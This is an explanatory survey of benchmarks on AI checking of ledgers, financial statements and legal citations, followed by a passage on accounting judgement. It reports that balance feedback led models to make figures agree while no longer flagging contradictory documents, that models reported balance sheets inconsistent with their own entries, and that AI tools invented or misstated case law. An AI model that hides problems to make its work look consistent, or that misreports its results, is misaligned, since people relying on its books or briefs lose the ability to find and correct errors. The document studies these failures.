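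The benchmark has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, and accountants wrote the grading criteria. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. But no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary bookkeeping because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that earlier leading models had done badly on.

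In their review of 74 failures by the top three models, most were failures of reasoning, and none came from misusing the software. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An entry like that can balance and leave the cash total unchanged, so neither of the old checks would catch it.

### From documents to a balance sheet

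Most bookkeeping starts from a pile of documents, and errors can enter at several points before the accounts are finished. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between some of these points. Each of its 710 test records is a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers for an invented business, some of them irrelevant. The model has to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet.

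In 480 of the records, the documents are consistent. The researchers scored the balance sheets for these records in two ways. The first score is the share that were exactly right as the model reported them. For the second, ordinary software added the model's own journal entries to the opening balances and checked the resulting balance sheet.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its entries correct | Gap (points) |
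|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 |

Four of the six models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then reported a different one. Grok-4.3 has a small gap partly because it wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have.

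This gap is easy to remove in practice, because an accounting package can add up the entries. The remaining work is harder, and even with software doing the sums, the best model got the balance sheet right only 54.8% of the time. However, the test used mostly small and mid-sized models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better.

The citations were less accurate than the numbers. In a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right accounts and amount. Firmer instructions to cite correctly lowered this rate by only 1.4 points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the errors seem to come mainly from choosing between similar documents.

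The scoring is strict because an entry must cite exactly the expected set of documents. But an incomplete citation can still prevent a reviewer from checking the entry. In one record, a manufacturer receives an invoice for £37,480.16, and a separate notice gives an exchange rate of $1.3234 to the pound. The correct entry is $49,601.24, which a reviewer cannot reproduce from the invoice alone. When the company later pays $51,422.78 because the rate has moved, the extra $1,821.54 is a currency loss, and checking it also requires the payment record.

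Gemini 3 Flash rarely chose the wrong account. On the 480 consistent records, the researchers counted 85 entries with the wrong account and 3,890 that cited the wrong documents. However, the benchmark gives the model a closed list of accounts and fixes the accounting policy in advance. It therefore leaves out most of the difficulty of an entry like the one for the roof, where the company first has to decide what its policy means.

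### Feedback that hides contradictions

In the other 230 records, contradictions between the documents make a valid balance sheet impossible. The model should report the contradiction, name its type and leave the balance sheet empty. Overall, the six models flagged a problem in 80% of attempts and named the right type in 72%.

The detection rate varied widely by type of error. Models identified 98% of bank statements whose closing balance did not fit the transactions listed, but only 23% of claims for recoverable tax that the documents did not support. They identified just 60% of invoices whose totals did not add up. A fixed-rule check could catch all of those invoices if it read the figures correctly.

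Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving models feedback from the ledger software. If a model's balance sheet didn't match its entries, the software returned the discrepancy in each section, such as current assets of $48,500 on the balance sheet but $51,300 according to the entries. The software did not give the right answer, and the model had one chance to revise its work.

The share of reported balance sheets that were correct rose by 30 to 33 points in the three models tested. But the models became worse at reporting contradictions, with drops of 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The set contained only 23 contradictory records, so these drops amount to 12, four and three records, and the last could be due to chance. A second round of feedback increased Gemini 3 Flash's drop to 21.7 points, or five records, which was statistically significant.

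The researchers' explanation is that feedback about balances pushes the model to make the figures agree in its next draft, even when it should be questioning the documents.

The trade-off matters because a person often needs to know about a contradiction in the documents. One of the records contains an invoice that charges no sales tax because the customer has an exemption certificate. The certificate has expired, and a tax notice in the same bundle gives California's rate as 8.25%, so the missing tax on a $10,000 invoice would be $825. If the model reports the problem, somebody can ask the customer for a valid certificate or correct the invoice. If it instead records the invoice as it stands, the entry still balances and the balance sheet still agrees with the entries, but the company may owe $825 that appears nowhere in its books.

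The feedback would therefore leave a company with fewer visible errors but more hidden ones, and a company that looked only at the total balance-sheet score would see a clear improvement. It is safer to check for contradictions in a separate step, before any feedback about balances, and to keep every flag from that step until a person has dealt with it, though Tumpati and colleagues did not test this. Training might produce the same trade-off if it rewards balanced books but not reporting bad documents.

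### Checking finished statements

Investors, auditors and regulators often see only the finished accounts. These consist mainly of a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, and many of their figures have to agree. The cash at the end of the cash flow statement, for example, should equal the cash on the balance sheet.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) took figures from the annual filings of 43 large US companies, changed one number at a time and tested whether a checker could tell the altered statements from the clean ones. A program with 15 fixed rules raised no false alarms and found 52.8% of the errors. It found every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14.2% of those that broke a link between one year and the next. At the tightest setting, the size of an error made little difference. If no rule used the altered figure, the program missed a 20% change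 just as it missed a 0.5% change.

Expanded to 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every clean statement. The extra rules wrongly assumed that the statements showed every line. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory came to $18.2 billion, but its total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statement left out the items that made up the other $16.8 billion.

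AI models made the same mistake. Panda completed one test run with each of 14 models, and nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treated a real difference as an error. The prompt probably contributed, since it listed simplified sums for the models to check, and Panda does not claim that they would do as badly with another prompt.

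Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in the test with no false alarms, but some of the errors were easier to spot than real ones would be. Increasing $532 million by half a percent gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms.

Verifying a financial statement takes some knowledge of what it omits. A check inside the company can avoid much of this problem because the ledger contains every line behind the total. A regulator or investor who sees only the total has to judge whether a discrepancy comes from an error or a missing line.

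Electronic filing supplies part of the missing structure. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure, such as one for total assets. The tags come from a standard list, and each figure has a unit and a date or period. A company can state in the file which items add up to which total. Validation software can then check that each tag exists, that no required label is missing and that the items add up to the stated totals.

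This is similar to type checking in a program, and it has the same weakness. If a company puts the tag for buildings on a figure that is really for repairs, the filing can still pass, because the tag exists, the unit is dollars and the sums may work. Somebody has to check that the tag matches what the figure means. Panda notes that tagging errors remain common in US filings. AI models are not yet an obvious solution. Panda reports that their accuracy on FinAuditing, a benchmark built from real XBRL filings, fell by 60% to 90% when they had to work across several documents with a layered structure.

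Brazilian companies also file their journals and tax records electronically, which allows much more detailed checks. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a full year of these filings for each of 30 invented companies. Each company's filings contained one error that a program could find by rule, such as a duplicated entry, and one that called for judgement, such as a personal expense among business costs. A fixed-rule program found 28 of the 30 errors of the first kind, with 11 false alarms. It found none of the second kind because it had no rules for them, although Theodoro and Theodoro note that such rules could be written.

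The better of two AI agents found 57.8% of the errors of each kind. It missed many errors that the fixed rules would have caught, though it could have run those rules at any time. In roughly 40% of their runs, the agents used up their permitted steps without reporting anything. These results are exploratory because the agents could open a file that revealed the types of error, though that flaw should have helped them.

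In a later study, also exploratory, Theodoro and Theodoro calculated the cost of each result by adding the expected fines for missed errors to the cost of following up false alarms. The system with the lowest total cost used an AI model only to transcribe scanned pages and left all the checking to fixed rules. On documents with new wording, an AI agent did better than the rules only because the rules could not read dates on delivery stamps that spelled out the month. The rules missed all 15 errors that depended on those dates, while the agent found them all. For the three types of error where the new wording changed how the document described a transaction, the agent found 20 of 45.

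## Legal citations, from existence to correct application

When lawyers state a legal rule in a court filing, they normally cite an earlier decision that supports it. Software can check parts of a citation mechanically, but a citation can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong one for the client's case.

Suppose a brief cites *Robers v. United States*, 572 U.S. 639, 642 (2014). The decision starts on page 639 of volume 572 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of US Supreme Court decisions. The passage that supports the lawyer's point is on page 642.

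Robers had taken part in a mortgage fraud. When nobody repaid the loans, the banks took two houses and later sold them for less than they had lent. A federal law makes convicted offenders repay their victims, minus the value of any property returned. The Supreme Court decided that the houses did not count as returned property, because the property the banks had lost was the money they lent, so only the money from selling the houses reduced the debt. If a bank had lent $200,000, taken a house worth $150,000 and later sold it for $120,000, the offender would owe $80,000. Counting the house itself as returned property would reduce this to $50,000.

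### Seven questions about one citation

A full check of the citation has to answer seven questions:

| Question | Data needed | Method | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A database of decisions | Look up the volume and page | Real cases are missing from the database |
| Does the name match the reference? | The same database | Compare the names | Abbreviations and typing errors |
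| Is the page right? | The text with official page numbers | Find the passage and read off the page | Free databases often lack the page numbers |
| Is the quotation exact? | The full text | Match the words one by one | Brackets, omissions and scanning errors |
| Does the case say what the brief claims? | The full text | Compare the meanings | Claims that are nearly right but too broad |
| Is it still good law? | Later decisions that discuss it | Use a citator | Rules that the case took from another, overruled case |
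| Does it govern these facts? | The client's facts, the local law and competing cases | Legal judgement | Competent lawyers disagree |

A citator is a service that tracks how later decisions have treated an earlier one, including whether a court has overruled it.

With the right data, ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists and whether its name, page number and quoted wording are correct. For example, the *United States Reports* has no volume 972, so a citation to it must be wrong. The reference 569 U.S. 50 is real, but it belongs to *Millbrook v. United States*, so a brief that attaches it to *Robers* has the wrong name or the wrong number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can detect both kinds of error. Checking a page, a quotation or a claim about the content requires the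 opinion, the court's written explanation of its decision.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University built a benchmark to measure how well AI models find five types of error: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong pages, inexact quotations and misrepresented content. It does not cover whether a case is still good law or fits the client's facts.

The benchmark has 1,300 short excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 of them from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements by older AI models about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

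The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without search tools. With tools, each model worked as an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, and look for passages inside an opinion. The agent recorded every citation, quotation and claim, and marked each as correct, false or pending. It could take at most 30 steps per excerpt.

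GPT-5 did best. As an agent it had a recall of 82.8% and a precision of 47.6%, compared with 63.1% and 42.9% without tools. Precision would probably be lower on a careful lawyer's brief, which has far fewer errors to find. These figures come from the version of the paper dated 4 May 2026, which also gives the recall for each type of error:

| Type of error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 agent's recall | Recall of the other four agents |
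|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | 100% | 58.1% to 96.8% |
| Mismatched name | 189 | 97.1% | 52.9% to 94.1% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 18.2% | 16.4% to 25.5% |
| Inexact quotation | 167 | 82.6% | 32.6% to 67.4% |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | 84.0% | 49.6% to 55.7% |

Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. When Liu and colleagues reviewed its errors on existence, names and quotations, they found that in a quarter of the misses, the agent ran out of steps before it had checked everything. In another 21.4%, it stopped early, overlooked part of a citation or returned its answer in the wrong format. It often wasted steps repeating a search that had already failed. Checking a whole brief would be considerably harder, because the typical excerpt contained only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

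The agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276, and another misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer". The researchers had assumed that the original briefs were correct, so they had to change their answer key.

### Cases missing from the database

The cheapest way to check a citation is to look it up, and the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers a free tool for this. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the developer version compares every citation in a brief with a database of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find.

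A citation that the lookup can't find may still be real. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, CourtListener lacked 2,854, or about 10%. Most of the missing citations were to decisions that lawyers identify by a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases.

The test excerpts contained 129 of these missing but correct citations, so any flag on them was a false alarm. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. The weaker models seem to have treated absence from CourtListener as proof of fabrication, while GPT-5 usually looked elsewhere. When it could not find a decision cited as 1996 WL 451054, for example, it searched the web and found a court document with the same number and the same party, Evans. The paper gives two different counts of how many citations GPT-5 confirmed, 24 and 41. GPT-5 left many of the rest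 pending.

A good lookup tool needs to distinguish three results: the case is in the database, the citation belongs to a different case, or the database has no record of it. Only the second result proves an error. For the third, somebody has to search a commercial database, which can cost up to $100 a query.

Canada has less of this problem because the nonprofit CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote about it, so a person had to do the search.

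### False citations in court filings

The best-known failure of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers filed a brief containing decisions invented by ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities for the case, which a lookup would have exposed.

Liu and colleagues combined their own search with Damien Charlotin's database and counted more than 1,000 filings with false citations. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has since identified more, bringing his count to 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The count was 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed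 lawyers at more than 800. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

New cases may be becoming less frequent. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. These total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has evidently added many older cases since then. Late entries will probably raise the counts for recent quarters too, which may erase some of the decline.

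Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. An experiment by Liu and colleagues found less steady improvement. They had eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations for nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Both accounts may be right, since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and the decline in court cases began in 2026.

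Charlotin's database is a poor measure of subtler errors. It includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on false material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed. The 50 latest entries in early May 2026 suggest that detection is uneven. Fabricated material appears in 42 of them and a misrepresented authority in 15, but only one involves misrepresentation alone. The likelier explanation is that a missing case or a false quotation makes a judge suspicious, and the judge then reads the other citations closely. A less likely one is that AI systems rarely misrepresent a case without also inventing something.

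### Page numbers and exact quotations

The GPT-5 agent caught only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, though a clerk with the printed volume could check them without any legal skill by turning to the cited page and looking for the passage. It caught 84.0% of the misrepresentations, even though catching those requires reading and understanding an opinion.

The main cause is missing page numbers, which come from commercial publishers and are often left out of free databases. A more capable model can't read them either if they aren't in the text. Qwen3.5-27B did much worse than GPT-5 overall but slightly better on pages, at 25.5%. A law firm could probably fix most of this by giving the checker page-numbered text from a commercial database, although Liu and colleagues did not test that.

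An automatic check can miss an error that any clerk would catch, but a model with an unnumbered copy of the opinion can still catch many obvious misstatements.

Quotations are easier to check because the words of an opinion are the same in every database. The benchmark's errors change a word or two but keep the meaning. In one excerpt, "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions". The GPT-5 agent missed about one in six of these changes, and two of the weaker models missed two-thirds. Ordinary software that compares the quotation with the opinion word by word should catch nearly all of them, so it makes sense to let a model find the opinion and software do the comparison.

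The software needs rules for legitimate changes to quotations. Lawyers put brackets around letters they alter, as in "[T]he parties", and use dots for words they leave out. Without such rules, the check will wrongly flag most long quotations. Some differences remain arguable. Liu and colleagues could not decide whether "factchecking" for "fact checking" was an error, and did not penalise a model for either answer.

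An exact match also doesn't show whose view a quotation expresses. Judges often set out a party's argument before rejecting it, and a decision may include a dissent by an outvoted judge. A sentence quoted from either will match the published text.

A lawyer can avoid a quotation check by removing the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using an AI tool to revise it and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Software that checks quotations would have flagged the original brief but passed the corrected one.

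### Misstated decisions

Checking a claim about what a court decided requires comparing the meaning of the claim with that of the opinion. An AI model can do this by finding the relevant part of the opinion and judging whether it supports the sentence in the brief. GPT-5's recall of 84.0% is good for a task that ordinary software can't do, but the errors it had to find in the benchmark were fairly obvious.

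About 258 of the 416 false statements were older AI models' mistaken accounts of a case's main ruling. The researchers made the other 158 or so by having a model rewrite correct statements from the briefs so that they were false but still sounded plausible. For example, one brief described members of the US Parole Commission as acting under a law about the District of Columbia, and the altered version said they were acting under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

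Both kinds of error contradict the opinion, so a checker needs only to find the right passage, where the law or outcome will be different. The 300 AI-written statements also favour a checker that flags readily. Since 258 of them are wrong, flagging every one would give a precision of 86% on that part of the benchmark. The task was still not trivial, because the weaker models missed around half of all the misrepresentations.

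Subtler errors leave less to find. Here are three misuses of Robers:

- **The brief reverses the decision.** It claims that a house the bank receives counts as a return of the loan. The opinion contains a sentence to the opposite effect.
- **The brief makes the decision too broad.** It claims that only the sale price of a house ever reduces what a lender can recover. The opinion supports most of this sentence, and the checker has to notice that a condition is missing: the Court was applying the law on repayment by convicted offenders.
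- **The brief describes the decision correctly but uses it in the wrong dispute.** Nothing in the sentence conflicts with the opinion. The error appears only when somebody compares the opinion with the client's situation and with the law that applies to it.

A checker given only the brief's sentence and the opinion can catch the reversed version and perhaps the broad one. It can't catch the misuse in the wrong dispute, however capable it is. The benchmark's recall figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many misapplied cases a model would find.

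### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal databases have tried to prevent false citations with AI tools that first search the database and then have a model write an answer from the results. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In early 2024, some of these companies advertised that it avoided or nearly eliminated invented material.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim at Stanford University in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4. They had publicly registered the questions beforehand so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is called a misgrounded citation.

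LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on just over one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4.

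Besides outright invention, the errors included misstatements of real cases. Westlaw's tool, for instance, gave two wrong answers whose citations would pass a lookup. One stated the opposite of the ruling in Robers, saying that the collateral (the property that secures a loan) counted as a return of part of the money. The other credited a court with recognising users' rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

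Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study because it had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was the wrong product for researching case law (Law360, *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). The researchers then added Westlaw's tool. The company replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis, whose product had performed best, published an article on the results, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

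The 42% and 90% figures may be compatible. Magesh and colleagues did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. They chose difficult questions, including some with false premises and some about recently overturned cases, and customers may ask easier ones. But outside researchers cannot check an internal test, and the Stanford results still disprove the claim that searching a database first eliminates hallucinations.

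The percentages describe products from the spring of 2024 and are now out of date, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) was still quoting them in June 2026. The problem has not gone away entirely. Three of the 50 entries from Charlotin's list name a LexisNexis product or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel as the AI tool, and all three involve fabricated cases. These entries can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with these tools without trouble.

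Hicks describes a newer test, by the legal AI company Harvey, that looked at complete briefs. In it, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points that their client could have contested, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Citation checks can't detect a needless concession or a missing argument, since neither involves a faulty citation.

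### Overruled cases

A lawyer normally uses a citator to check whether a decision is still good law. Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. The lawyer then has to read further, because a later court may have overruled only part of the decision. A later court may also have distinguished the case by finding that its rule does not fit a different set of facts, but this does not make the case bad law.

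Commercial citators require a subscription, and CourtListener does not yet have a citator. Free Law Project (2025) set out to build an open one with AI, starting with the simplest version of the task, recognising when one Supreme Court decision overrules another. Its test set of about 1,000 records included 149 decisions known to be overruled. By November 2026 the project was testing the citator against a larger benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts had helped build, according to Hicks, but had not yet released it.

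Even a perfect citator checks only the case that the brief cites, and Magesh and colleagues found several ways for law that is no longer valid to get past it. One answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But the rule in the answer came from a passage in *Reynolds* that described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A citator would have cleared *Reynolds* without warning the reader about *Casey*.

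In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on car searches, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. The citator would again show nothing wrong with *Lopez*, but anyone who read it would find the problem.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then withheld any citation with a red flag. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed a clue that would have led readers to the error. A checker should therefore flag statements of law that have no citation, as well as citations that fail its checks.

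### Whether the case governs the dispute

Suppose an honest borrower stops paying a $200,000 loan. The bank takes the house when it is worth $150,000, sells it a year later for $120,000, and sues for the rest. In a brief drafted by an AI system, the bank cites Robers to argue that the borrower owes $80,000, not $50,000. The reference and page are correct, the quotation is exact, the description of the Supreme Court's decision is accurate, and the citator shows no problem.

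Robers is still the wrong authority. The Court was interpreting a federal law about what convicted offenders owe their victims. This borrower has committed no crime, and the bank's claim depends on the loan contract and state law. A state court deciding that claim does not have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of the federal law. Some states instead credit the borrower with the fair value of the house, even if the lender receives less for it, so the borrower might owe only $50,000 there.

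A small change in the facts makes the question much harder. Suppose the borrower lied about their income to get the loan, and the bank sues for fraud in a state where no law or decision settles how to value the house. Robers does not bind the court, but the bank's lawyer can reasonably argue from its logic that because the bank lost money, only money makes up the loss. The borrower's lawyer can reply that the Court was interpreting a particular law, and that the bank chose to keep the house for a year while its value fell. The borrower's lawyer can also cite Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in Robers, which argues that a victim who holds on to collateral instead of selling it within a reasonable time should bear any further loss.

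Competent lawyers would disagree about which side has the better argument and about what counts as a reasonable time to sell a house in a falling market. A checker has no correct answer to compare the brief with, because none exists until a judge decides.

An argument like this requires several separate judgements, one of which is whether a statement in an opinion is a holding or a passing remark. The holding is the ruling the court needed to make to decide the case, and lower courts in the same system must follow it. A passing remark, or dictum, is anything the court could have left out without changing the result. If the opinion in Robers had added that car loans should work the same way, that sentence would have been a remark, because the case involved only houses. A lawyer could quote it exactly in a brief and still overstate its authority. The boundary is often unclear, because the same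 holding can be described narrowly, as a rule about houses in fraud cases, or broadly, as a rule about any collateral.

Because no two disputes are identical, lawyers also have to decide which differences in the facts matter. Similar wording is a poor guide. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about a deadline under the bankruptcy rules, it answered with a case about deadlines in the tax court. The search software presumably matched the two because both concerned court deadlines.

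Jurisdiction determines how much weight a decision carries. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its own region, but elsewhere it is only persuasive, meaning that a judge may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Software can record which court issued a decision and which courts it binds, so part of this check is mechanical. But the software also has to apply that information to the particular legal question, and AI tools have got this wrong. When asked what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim, Lexis+ AI replied that the region's appeals court had not settled the matter. It cited that court's latest decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, alongside older, conflicting rulings from lower courts. All of the cases were real, but according to Magesh and colleagues, *Lapham* controlled and the older rulings should not have counted against it.

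Contrary authority is harder to check because the problem may be a case that the brief leaves out. Software that checks only the citations in a brief will miss it. Finding it requires a new search that starts from the client's facts rather than the brief. An AI model can help by listing decisions that favour the other side, and a lawyer can then judge whether any is close enough to matter. Contrary authority may still exist even if the search finds none.

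Disagreement between lawyers also limits how precisely anyone can measure such errors. In the Stanford study, a fourth reviewer independently graded 48 sampled answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using the same written instructions as the first three. The new grades matched the original ones 85.4% of the time and differed on about seven answers. Most of those questions had a known answer, and agreement would probably be lower on an open question, such as whether a court should extend Robers to a lender's claim for fraud.

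## Accounting decisions with more than one defensible answer

A company's books can balance, match the bank's records and contain no arithmetic errors, and still mislead readers. Accounting standards leave many choices to the company's judgement, and some of those choices can make its reported results several times larger or smaller.

### One sale, two revenue figures

Suppose the company with the warehouse opens a website where furniture makers sell desks. A customer pays the company $1,000 for a desk. The company keeps $150 as commission and owes the maker the other $850. It could record the sale in two ways, shown here with debits as positive numbers and credits as negative ones:

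| Account | Full price | Commission only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Revenue | −1,000 | −150 |
| Cost of sales | +850 | |
| Owed to the maker | −850 | −850 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Both versions balance. They also show the same cash and the same debt to the maker, so neither a bank reconciliation nor the maker's own statement can reveal which one is right. Accountants call the first treatment gross and the second net. If the company sells 10,000 desks in a year and spends $1.2 million on staff and other costs, its results look like this:

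| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0m | $1.5m |
| Cost of sales | $8.5m | |
| Other costs | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Profit | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 3% | 20% |

An investor who values such companies at twice their revenue would pay $20 million for the business based on its gross revenue, but $3 million based on its net revenue.

Software resellers have faced this choice with much larger sums. Data#3, an Australian reseller, switched from gross to net reporting for some products, which cut its reported revenue for the year to June 2023 by A$1.67 billion but did not change its profit before tax. The switch followed questions from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator. ASIC warned in *Data#3 announces change to accounting policy for indirect software revenue recognition* that gross figures can give a misleading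 impression of a company's size. Data#3's *Financial Report 2025* (2025) still shows a wide gap between gross sales (A$3,003.7 million) and revenue (A$853.0 million).

The IT reseller Atea made the same switch a year and a half earlier. According to Atea's *Change in accounting policy due to Agenda Decision from IFRS Interpretations Committee*, the switch reduced its reported 2021 revenue by 12.8 billion Norwegian kroner, about a third of the total. Its operating margin rose from 2.5% to 3.7%, although profit, the balance sheet and cash flow stayed the same.

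### Indicators that conflict

Under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, how much revenue a company records from a sale depends on whether it controls the goods before the customer receives them. If it does, it is a principal and records the full price. If it only arranges for somebody else to supply them, it is an agent and records its commission. Control means being able to decide what happens to the goods and to obtain nearly all the remaining benefit from them.

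If it is unclear who has control, the company considers three indicators: whether it is primarily responsible for fulfilling the promise to the customer, whether it bears inventory risk (the risk of being left with goods it can't sell), and whether it sets the price. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 15 IE*, a set of worked examples published with the standard, includes these four:

| Business | Responsible to the customer? | Inventory risk? | Sets the price? | Result |
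|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website selling other suppliers' goods | No | No | No | Agent |
| Office maintenance done by subcontractors | Yes | Largely avoided | Yes | Principal |
| Airline tickets bought in advance and resold | No, the airline is | Yes | Yes | Principal |
| Restaurant vouchers | No | No | Jointly with the restaurants | Agent |

The voucher seller, for instance, takes 100 from the customer, passes 70 to the restaurant and records revenue of 30.

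A program that called any company with at least two of the indicators a principal would get all four examples right, so testing it on them could mislead a developer into thinking it works. IFRS 15 gives the indicators no fixed weights, and they are only aids to deciding who has control. In a fifth example, about custom-built equipment, the company concludes that it is a principal without using them.

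People make the same mistake as the program. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the international standards, collected complaints about this part of IFRS 15 when it reviewed the standard. The IASB staff paper *Principal versus agent considerations* (2024) reports that some companies skip the question of control and treat the indicators as a checklist. A few respondents also doubted the indicators themselves. They said, for example, that a company that must take back unwanted goods bears inventory risk, but that this is no evidence that it controlled the goods before the sale.

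Software licences are harder than any of the four examples because the facts relevant to a single indicator can support opposite answers. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *IFRIC Update April 2022* (2022) considers a reseller that advises a customer, agrees a price and then orders licences from the manufacturer, which issues them in the customer's name. Both companies are responsible to the customer in some respects. The manufacturer must make the software work, while the reseller deals with the customer and cannot return or resell the licences if its advice was wrong and the customer refuses them. The reseller has no inventory risk before the customer receives the licences, but has some from then until the customer accepts them. It sets the price, though competition may leave it little choice.

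The Committee, which answers questions about applying the international standards, did not decide whether this reseller was a principal or an agent. It concluded that the answer depended on the contracts and that the reseller would have to use its judgement.

The desk website could be in the same position. If the makers set the prices, ship the desks and handle returns, the company is clearly an agent. But suppose the company sets the prices and has to keep any returned desks, while the makers still ship from their own stock and honour the warranty. One accountant could record $150 of revenue, arguing that the company never controls a desk before delivery because it can't send that desk to anyone else. Another could record $1,000 because the company sets the prices and has to keep returned desks.

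### An impairment estimate

Some judgements are about amounts. Under the international rules, a company may not show an asset at more than it can recover by using or selling the asset. If the recoverable amount is lower than the recorded amount, the company records the difference as an impairment loss.

Suppose the company owns a small delivery business, which its accounts show at $1.2 million and which it could not sell for more than it would earn by keeping it. The company expects the business to generate $100,000 of cash next year, and a little more each year after that. The value today of all that cash is:

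> value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate reflects the return that investors would want for taking the risk. Small changes in either rate decide whether there is a loss:

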